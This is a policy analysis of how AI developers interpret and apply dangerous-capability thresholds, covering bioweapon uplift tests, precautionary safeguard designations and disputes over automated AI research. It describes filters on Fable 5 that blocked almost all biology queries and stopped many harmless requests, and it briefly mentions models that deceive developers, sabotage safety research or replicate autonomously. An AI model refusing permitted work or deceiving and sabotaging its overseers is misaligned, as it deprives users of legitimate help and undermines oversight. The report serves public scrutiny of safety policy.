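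Interpreting the expert ratings requires a similar choice. Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is comparable to a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. The wording of the threshold suggests that a model must score 4, which no expert has given any model. Anthropic doesn't say whether one 4 would be enough or most experts would have to agree. The highest score may matter more than the median, since an attacker needs only one person who can get excellent work out of the model.

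Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (also cited in this report as thezvi) reviewed its safety results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to the system card passages he quotes, participants had 16 hours to complete one of two research exercises, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

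If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times as fast. Opus 5.5 would have made it 4.2 times as fast, assuming the same time limit. A developer that defined significant uplift as a fivefold saving in time would therefore have declared the threshold crossed with Mythos 5.2. But these figures are the graders' estimates, since no comparison group did the work without AI.

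In the first exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in the second 14 of 16, said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. This isn't clear evidence that the model replaced missing expertise, because the task could still be possible in three weeks, which is roughly what the graders estimated. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR pointed out about Anthropic's staff survey.

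The feasibility ratings suggest a different conclusion, because no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at recognising whether an idea was new and which technical details mattered. A team could save weeks of work and still have a plan that fails. Feasibility is closer than speed to what the threshold describes, because a model that helps produce an unworkable plan hasn't replaced the specialist who could have fixed it.

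### What result would have been enough?

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. He worries that each model does slightly better than the last, so no single release looks like the moment to act. He doubts that Anthropic's method would catch the important change in advance.

In its published reasoning, Anthropic identified several weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Later in September, Anthropic called some of these weaknesses "disqualifying" and reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. A model without these weaknesses would presumably be much closer to crossing the threshold, so outsiders can use the list as a partial guide to what to look for.

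But the list has no cutoffs. Human specialists also make mistakes and have unoriginal ideas, so a model doesn't have to be free of these faults to replace one. Anthropic could also find new weaknesses in each model and treat those as disqualifying. It could guard against this by deciding in advance how good a submission would have to be, perhaps by having graders blindly compare submissions from AI-assisted teams with those from world-leading specialists. Recruiting the specialists would be difficult, but even a small comparison would test the threshold's wording better than an estimate of time saved.

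SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that this problem is worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because there is less agreement about what should count as dangerous. In cybersecurity, an AI model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run the attack, so testers can see whether it worked. But people can agree that a model has this ability and still disagree about what the policy then requires.

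### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For that level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against misalignment. The latter are meant to stop a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their safety research.

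OpenAI did not apply the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's system card, it explained that they were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

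The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required the safeguards for any model at the High level. On that reading, OpenAI had broken its own policy and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time.

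The watchdog had the better argument about the text, because the requirement attached to the High level did not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy, because a model that can't work for long without supervision has fewer chances to cause serious harm by itself, even if it is good at hacking. That is a reason to add the condition to the framework, but it doesn't show that the condition was already there. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version in September 2026.

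Adding a second condition can only make a requirement harder to trigger, just as a threshold is harder to trigger when a model has to pass the cutoff on every test instead of any one. Under OpenAI's reading, the results of autonomy tests can also decide whether the safeguards apply, although the framework treats autonomy less precisely than cybersecurity.

### Clarifying, narrowing and amending

A company clarifies a term when it writes down what the term already meant, so the same models cross the threshold as before. It narrows the term in practice when it keeps the wording but applies it to fewer models. It amends the threshold openly when it changes the text and publishes the new version.

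It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has clarified a threshold or narrowed it, because both can appear as a new explanation of an old phrase. OpenAI presented its condition about autonomy as a clarification, while its critics saw it as a narrowing. Internal notes from before the model was tested could show who was right, but the public rarely sees them. An explanation is therefore much more convincing if the company publishes it before knowing which models will benefit, whereas OpenAI published its explanation in the system card of the model that the explanation exempted.

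Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can decide how to interpret the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but changing the text requires approval from the board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The policy doesn't require a changelog entry for a new interpretation, even though it could matter as much as a change to the text.

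The categories can overlap. In April 2026, Anthropic said one update was mostly clarifying but included some substantive changes to how the company applied its threshold for automated research. That threshold also depends on a disputed phrase, "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a clearer case of a company openly changing the wording. Anthropic reworded it on 26 May 2026, listed the change in its changelog, and covered it in its August risk report. The notes on the April Mythos Preview system card in *CB Threat Models* record the earlier version.

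| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replace a world-leading specialist |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

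These changes make the threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. Replacing a world-leading specialist is a much higher bar than giving significant help, so fewer models should meet the new wording on that point. But the old wording required the potential for harm far beyond that of COVID-19, and the new wording also includes weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19. A model that could replace the specialist and help create a weapon about that harmful might have crossed only the new threshold.

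Anthropic said the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about. thezvi accepted the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that, because a model might make an attack possible in other ways. For example, it could help a team that already has a specialist work much faster. The old wording would count that as significant help, but it's doubtful that the new wording would.

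About two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold, though it called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also believed that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the old threshold's wording on help. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also required the potential for much greater harm, but Anthropic would have had a harder time explaining why it hadn't.

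Anthropic applied expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5 anyway, so the rewording probably affected the model's classification more than its safeguards. Outsiders can see from the changelog that the wording changed shortly before a difficult decision, and they can compare both versions with the evidence on Mythos 5. But they can't tell from the one-line entry whether early results from the model influenced the change. Anthropic could have made the amendment easier to trust by also judging Mythos 5 under the old wording.

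## When is a capability ruled out, and what follows if it cannot be?

A developer can decide what its threshold means and still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it, so it needs a default rule for when safeguards apply. Under a rule-out rule, they apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Under a show-first rule, they apply only once the developer has shown that the model has it.

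Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model could give a novice serious help with a weapon, and the developer wants 95% confidence either way. The developer has to apply the safeguards if the rule requires them until the capability is ruled out, but not if the rule requires them only once the capability is confirmed. The two rules lead to the same decision only if the chance is below 5% or above 95%.

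Evidence about weapons rarely gets that close to certainty, because nobody can responsibly test a whole attack and at least one step always goes untested. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that when a threshold describes the final result, a gap in the evidence becomes a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Under a rule that requires safeguards unless the capability is ruled out, the same gap is a reason to apply them.

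Anthropic came close to using both rules in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1. It checked the model against the threshold for known weapons using automated tests with benchmarks for "notable" capability. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. But on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the threshold and treated it as though it had.

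For novel weapons, two automated tests covered the design of RNA sequences and predictions about the shells of harmless viruses used in gene therapy. The model beat the lower of two benchmarks on the first test and the only benchmark on the second. This time Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It considered these skills necessary but not sufficient, and experts who worked with the model had found its ideas weak and its judgement poor.

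Those weaknesses are evidence that the model lacks the ability, so the two conclusions don't contradict each other. But the evidence on known weapons also had gaps, and Anthropic did not count those gaps in the model's favour.

The better default depends partly on the cost of the safeguards. If they cost C and would prevent expected harm worth H when the model has the ability, they are worth applying when the chance that it has the ability is greater than C ÷ H. That chance has to be above 5% if the harm is 20 times the cost, and above 80% if the harm is only 1.25 times the cost. The first case is more realistic for thresholds that concern thousands of deaths, which is a good argument for a rule-out rule. The formula also implies that a developer can reasonably apply cheaper safeguards on weaker evidence.

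### From warning scores to strong arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on warning scores that the company chose in advance. If a model stayed below them, with the sixfold buffer described earlier, Anthropic could treat the capability as ruled out.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict for the danger they stood for, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

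Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided the case for ruling out a capability into four parts. Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious threats, and argue convincingly that it hadn't left out any that carried substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and explain the results. It had to show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker couldn't get sufficiently useful work out of the model. Finally, it had to estimate informally how much scores would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests.

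Under this rule-out rule, if Anthropic could not make the case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needed the next tier as well. Anthropic predicted in a footnote that there might be a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk.

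The standard also required that a model be unlikely to reach the threshold even after people improved it with widely accessible methods, unless those methods advanced surprisingly fast. A model below the threshold could therefore fail the standard because someone might soon make it more capable.

Anthropic could rule out both automated research thresholds by showing that a model fell short of the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint for software tasks. The reasoning is sound, because a model that can't do a day's programming can't replace a researcher. But once models can do those tasks, Anthropic has to make the harder argument that they still fall short of the research thresholds.

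Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced precise commitments with vague ones and could now change its standards as it went. The new rule was indeed harder for outsiders to check, because they can compare a score with a published number but can't easily judge what is "sufficiently far". But it was stricter in one way, because it also required Anthropic to explain why a score was low and which threats it had considered, whereas under the old rule a low score could be enough to rule out a capability.

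Since Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that, for known weapons, a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model. A developer could make that argument about a model that has the dangerous ability if the safeguards were good enough. Ruling the ability out is therefore no longer the only way to show that the risk is low.

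The new version dropped the general rule that Anthropic would treat an unsettled threshold as crossed. The burden of proof now depended on how each threshold was worded. The sabotage threshold applied once it was "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. The automated research threshold applied when Anthropic "determine[d]" that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The sabotage wording is close to a rule-out rule, while the research wording is close to a show-first rule. Anthropic has since rewritten the research threshold, but in September 2026 it still depended on what the company determined.

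### The argument over the yellow line

After the October 2024 update, critics and Anthropic staff argued online about what the original policy had required. That policy had defined one ASL-3 threshold as early signs that a model could replicate itself autonomously, "as defined by" a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. But in its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called a 50% score on five such tasks a "yellow line". One critic objected that the policy had made 50% the threshold itself and that Anthropic was now treating it as only a warning.

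An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that only the terminology differed. Inside the company, "red line" meant the dangerous ability, and "yellow line" meant the score above which Anthropic could no longer rule that ability out. The yellow line should therefore be lower, and passing it should be enough to trigger the next tier of safeguards. The critic was not persuaded, because nothing in the original policy seemed to let Anthropic use its own judgement once a model had passed 50%.

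Another participant reread the text and mostly sided with the employee. The appendix called the five tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change, so the 50% figure applied to a general kind of task that takes an expert two to eight hours. On this reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. It had either chosen a poor warning test or failed to explain that it considered these particular tasks easy. The critic accepted the correction. Anthropic had already acknowledged that the old policy was unclear about whether changing the tasks required changing the policy.

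The scoring rule also supports the employee's reading. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model that solved each task in only 7% of its attempts would have about an even chance of passing any one task, and so about an even chance of passing the three out of five it needed. This rule is sensibly cautious as a warning, but it would be a strange way to define a model that can replicate itself.

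Both readings called for stronger safeguards when a model scored above the line. If Anthropic distrusted the result, it could look for better evidence that the model lacked the ability, but only under the reading that treated the score as a warning. Under the other reading, the score defined the threshold, so Anthropic would have had to apply the safeguards or amend its policy.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

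OpenAI's framework leaves the Safety Advisory Group to decide how much doubt is acceptable, so it doesn't commit the company to either default. In practice, OpenAI has often treated a model as High when it couldn't rule that level out.

OpenAI has not treated uncertainty about capabilities consistently, even for a single model. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it counted uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity capability against the model, but counted uncertainty about its autonomy in the model's favour, which exempted OpenAI from the safeguards against misalignment.

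Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds cautiously. The burden of proof in the closer assessment that follows an alert matters more than the alert, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify it.

The rule in Anthropic's version 2.2 was stricter than Google's, at least on paper. If a closer assessment had left Anthropic unsure, it would have had to apply the safeguards. Google could respond to the same uncertainty by reporting an alert and continuing to watch the model.

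### The main precautionary designations

The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI acted because it could not rule out an ability. It also includes the novel-weapons decision on Mythos 5, where Anthropic added safeguards without a designation.

| Date | Model and ability | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, known weapons | Could not rule it out | Applied ASL-3 safeguards |
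| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of High | Applied the safeguards for High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Could not rule out High | Applied safeguards against misuse but not misalignment |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, known weapons | Treated as crossed | Applied the matching safeguards |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Not crossed, but less clear than before | Expanded its biology safeguards anyway |
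| August 2026 | Astra, cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical | Ran more tests, then declared the level met |

Anthropic set the pattern with Opus 4, which it tested on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, virology problems and several other tasks. It could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that ASL-3 was meant to guard against. In response, it added AI filters that checked requests and answers for dangerous weapons content, paid people to report ways around the filters, and tightened security against theft of the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called this response "precautionary and provisional".

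Two months later, OpenAI made its first such designation in biology. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model would help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast on LessWrong, matches OpenAI's High level to the Anthropic threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed. The two companies therefore became unable to rule out roughly the same ability at about the same time.

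Google DeepMind's alerts also began in 2025, when the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In response, the company sped up its work on safeguards. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons. These alerts, like those for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, are weaker than a precautionary designation, because Google did not treat the models as having reached the critical level.

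By 2026 Anthropic routinely took the precaution of treating its new models as capable of helping with known weapons. It did this with Mythos 5 and focused on the harder question of novel weapons, then took the same approach to Mythos 5.1 in September. With version 5.2 in November, it again found that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It kept strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, the version available to everyone.

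### Has a precaution ever become a definite finding?

Anthropic called its decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 provisional because further testing might have shown that the model didn't need those safeguards. Obsolete notes that the company could then have moved the model back to ASL-2. Instead, Anthropic also released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, and its 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve those protections. The temporary precaution became the normal level of protection even though Anthropic had not settled whether Opus 4 needed it.

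Anthropic's designation of a later model, Mythos 5.1, is still precautionary. In the summary of the September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", where CB-1 is its label for the known-weapons threshold. But the detailed section is a better guide than the summary. There, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and describes earlier models as "conservatively treated" as having passed it. After presenting the test results, it concludes only that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross the threshold.

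Readers can easily miss this distinction. The LessWrong post on intermediate levels reports that Mythos 5 "meets" the known-weapons threshold, whereas Anthropic had written that "we treat the model as having" the capability. The safeguards are the same either way, but only meeting the threshold would be evidence that AI models can now give novices serious help with weapons.

Astra is a much clearer case because OpenAI went from being uncertain about the Critical level to reaching a definite finding within 25 days. A developer that keeps testing can therefore sometimes determine whether a model has reached a level instead of relying on a precaution. This is easier in cybersecurity than in biology because testers can watch a model attempt a cyberattack.

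### How far do these designations lower the threshold?

A precautionary designation sets the effective threshold at the point where the developer can no longer rule the capability out. In the earlier calculation, changing the burden of proof lowered the effective threshold from about 68 to 52, on a scale where the written threshold was 60. For a real policy, the dates give a rough idea of how large this shift is.

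Anthropic applied its known-weapons safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. More than 15 months later, it had a far more capable model and still couldn't say with full confidence that the model had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had waited for proof, the safeguards might have come at least 15 months later, assuming it would have tested its models in the same way.

That assumption is probably too generous, because a company that has already applied its safeguards has little reason to look for proof that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic might have found such proof sooner if much had depended on it. Still, the effect must have been substantial, since Opus 4's trial result was slightly below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had considered an acceptable risk.

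If a developer must keep safeguards in place until tests rule out a capability, better tests let it clear more capable models, so a cautious developer might remove safeguards after improving its tests. That would be the right decision if the new tests were reliable, but to outsiders it would look like a weaker commitment to safety.

### What the precaution costs

People with legitimate reasons to ask about biology are the most visibly affected. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, with filters that intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies this by noting that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of questions that switched users to the weaker Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad.

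About two months later, Anthropic reduced these blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic evidently considered most of the original blocks unnecessary, though it still bars riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos models. This helps established laboratories but is probably less useful to a student or an independent researcher who would struggle to pass verification.

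Anthropic imposed these restrictions, the broadest in the table, without declaring that a threshold had been crossed. An outsider who tracked only such declarations would have missed its most cautious decision.

Another drawback is that nobody learns whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing this question. That is a sensible use of limited staff, because the answer wouldn't change what the company does next. But others could use the answer. If someone stole the model, the government would want to know how dangerous it was without its safeguards. A developer planning to publish the weights of a similar model would also need to know, because users could remove its filters.

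The lack of a definite answer also makes the tests harder to improve. Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80 on the virology tasks is a guess about which scores should cause concern. Establishing that a model has or lacks the capability would help show whether that guess was too high or too low. After a series of precautionary designations, Anthropic has many scores above the benchmark but no established case to compare them with.

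### Pressure on the next threshold

Once a developer treats one threshold as crossed, the next one up becomes the focus. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. When Obsolete asked, Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and later pointed out that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was correct, but the policy lacked the detailed warning tests promised in 2023.

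The change mattered because Anthropic immediately had to rule out the higher thresholds for Opus 4. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to use the same four-part case to show that a model was sufficiently far from those thresholds too. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

That case would have been much harder to make for Mythos 5, which Anthropic believed could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. But by then version 3 had replaced that standard, and Anthropic only had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

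The evidence at this level also depends more on opinion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how heavily the decision relied on human-intensive evaluations. These can reveal weaknesses that automated tests miss, but they are slow, involve few people and are hard to repeat in the same way for the next model.

OpenAI is also developing tests of more advanced research skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model predicts which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A second test measures whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology. These skills would matter more to an expert than to a novice following a known recipe. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, so it's unclear what score would lead it to declare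 a higher capability level.

One proposed solution is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* suggests basing them on results that developers can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often people have to correct it. A developer would choose the trigger in advance. Once a model reached it, that partial evidence would be enough to require the developer to add safeguards or justify not adding them.

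Google already does some of this with its tracked capability levels, which attach lighter precautions to less severe harm. The triggers are hard to choose. One set at a fivefold saving in time might have flagged Mythos 5.2, even though its plans scored no more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If triggers go off too easily, users will face more restrictions like those on Fable 5. But a false alarm at an intermediate level should be less disruptive than one at the top, since the developer could respond with extra monitoring before blocking anything.

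### Are developers cautious only when it is cheap?

A sceptic could argue that developers choose precaution only when the safeguards are ready and affordable. On this view, a developer that can't rule out a capability will say so if it already has a filter to switch on. If the required safeguards don't exist yet, it will find a reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

The timing of Anthropic's first designation offers some support. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic explained that its weapons threat model involved many people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from people bypassing the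 filters than from theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still made ASL-3 easier to meet just before it first had to meet it.

GPT-5.3-Codex also fits the pattern, since OpenAI was precautionary about cyber misuse but not about autonomy. So does a less prominent result from September 2026. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but if the rule had strictly required Anthropic to rule the capability out, an inconclusive result would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

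The fact that the safeguards were ready for Opus 4 may show that the policy worked, rather than that Anthropic waited until caution was convenient, as the sceptic suspects. Version 2.2 made no exception for safeguards that weren't ready. If Anthropic could not apply ASL-3 immediately, it had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it would have to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. The company therefore had a strong reason to prepare its safeguards early.

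Some precautions also had serious drawbacks. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5, its best public model, which made it nearly useless to biologists. OpenAI's decision on Astra is an even better counterexample, because the Critical level requires a halt to development.

Cost should also have some influence, since by the earlier formula a developer with cheap safeguards should apply them on weaker evidence. The sceptic's complaint is justified when the developer also interprets the evidence differently, treating a test result as a serious warning if a filter is available but blaming the same result on a flawed test if it isn't.

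Outsiders see the precautionary designations that companies announce, but can't easily tell how often staff had similar doubts and management decided that the capability was ruled out. The known cases show that companies sometimes make precautionary decisions despite high costs, but there are too few cases to show that costs rarely prevent such decisions. Developers could provide better evidence by stating, before they test a model, which default applies to each threshold and what they will do if the result is inconclusive.

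## Why did judgements differ in 2026 on whether Anthropic had met its AI research threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had not met its threshold for automated AI research. On 5 November, METR judged that the company's July models might already have crossed that threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card that placed its newest model below the threshold, but the next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. The wording of the threshold was the same on 10 November as it had been in August.

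Judgements differed partly because Anthropic's models kept improving. But the threshold's wording also leaves a lot open, including whether to judge one model or the whole company, and whether to consider current or expected progress.

### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it considers easier to measure.

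A developer can meet the threshold in two ways. The substitution test asks whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The acceleration test asks whether AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. It has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve.
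- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

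These conditions require different levels of proof. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but Anthropic has to determine that the doubling has happened or is coming. Weak evidence that automation is the cause therefore counts towards a crossing, but if the evidence for the doubling itself is weak, that counts against one.

The November dispute was about acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. A model that can't do this is far from replacing the whole research staff.

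### How much is a doubling?

In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase "effective" computing ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers to improve algorithms three times as fast. In a normal year, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of three, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold gain. Computing power still provides only a factor of three, so better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27, equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress.

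Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast to meet the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation of Anthropic. Researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because progress also depends on computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that researchers would currently have to be perhaps ten times as productive, with a lot of uncertainty.

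Anthropic makes the same distinction in the policy, warning that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. The 100% median improvement that employees reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in February therefore fell far short of the threshold. By October, employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That fits Cotra's figure, but they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

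### What Anthropic changed in the text

Under version 3.0, from February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, replaced this with the substitution and acceleration tests. The required speedup was essentially the same, but Anthropic could now find that its progress had doubled without deciding which model was responsible. The acceleration test also covers large speedups short of full automation, which METR thought Anthropic's February risk report had missed.

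Between April and July, Anthropic made two more changes that made the acceleration test harder to meet. Version 3.1 compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest extended rate. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index of ability and the fastest earlier stretch reached 14, version 3.1 would require a rate of 20, double the expected rate, while version 3.4 would require 28, double the fastest.

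Progress is uneven, so without the extra comparison a company could cross the threshold simply by recovering from a slow year.

Anthropic also changed the condition about the future, from requiring in April that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration to requiring by July that this seem likely. A one-off improvement in training methods might meet the April wording, because it could conceivably start a chain of further improvements, but fail the July wording.

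These edits can't explain why the judgements differed between August and November, because all of them came after version 3.4 took effect.

### From "not yet" to "met"

METR published two documents on 5 November. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed that section of the August report, while the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company was progressing in October. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's own statements.

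| Date in 2026 | Who judged, and where | What they judged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, risk report | Its models and research at the time | Not met |
| 5 November | METR, review of that report | The models of 15 July | Plausibly crossed already |
| 5 November | METR, acceleration assessment | Progress as of October | About twice the earlier rate |
| First week of November | Anthropic, amended prospectus | The company | "May imminently meet" |
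| 9 November | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | One model | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment | Future models and overall progress | Met |

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa recounts that its central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

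METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's doubts about the estimate were a reason to lean towards "not met", but readers of the public version couldn't see how close the decision was.

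METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed only about the threshold, which it described as an "early warning".

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's capability index, whose scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

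Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A developer could not have used this evidence to declare the threshold met if it required proof of a doubling, or to declare it unmet if it first had to rule one out.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with much of what METR had found. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. McCandlish shares the final decision on the threshold with the chief executive, so METR and one of the two decision-makers seem to have interpreted the evidence similarly.

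### Observing a doubling or expecting one

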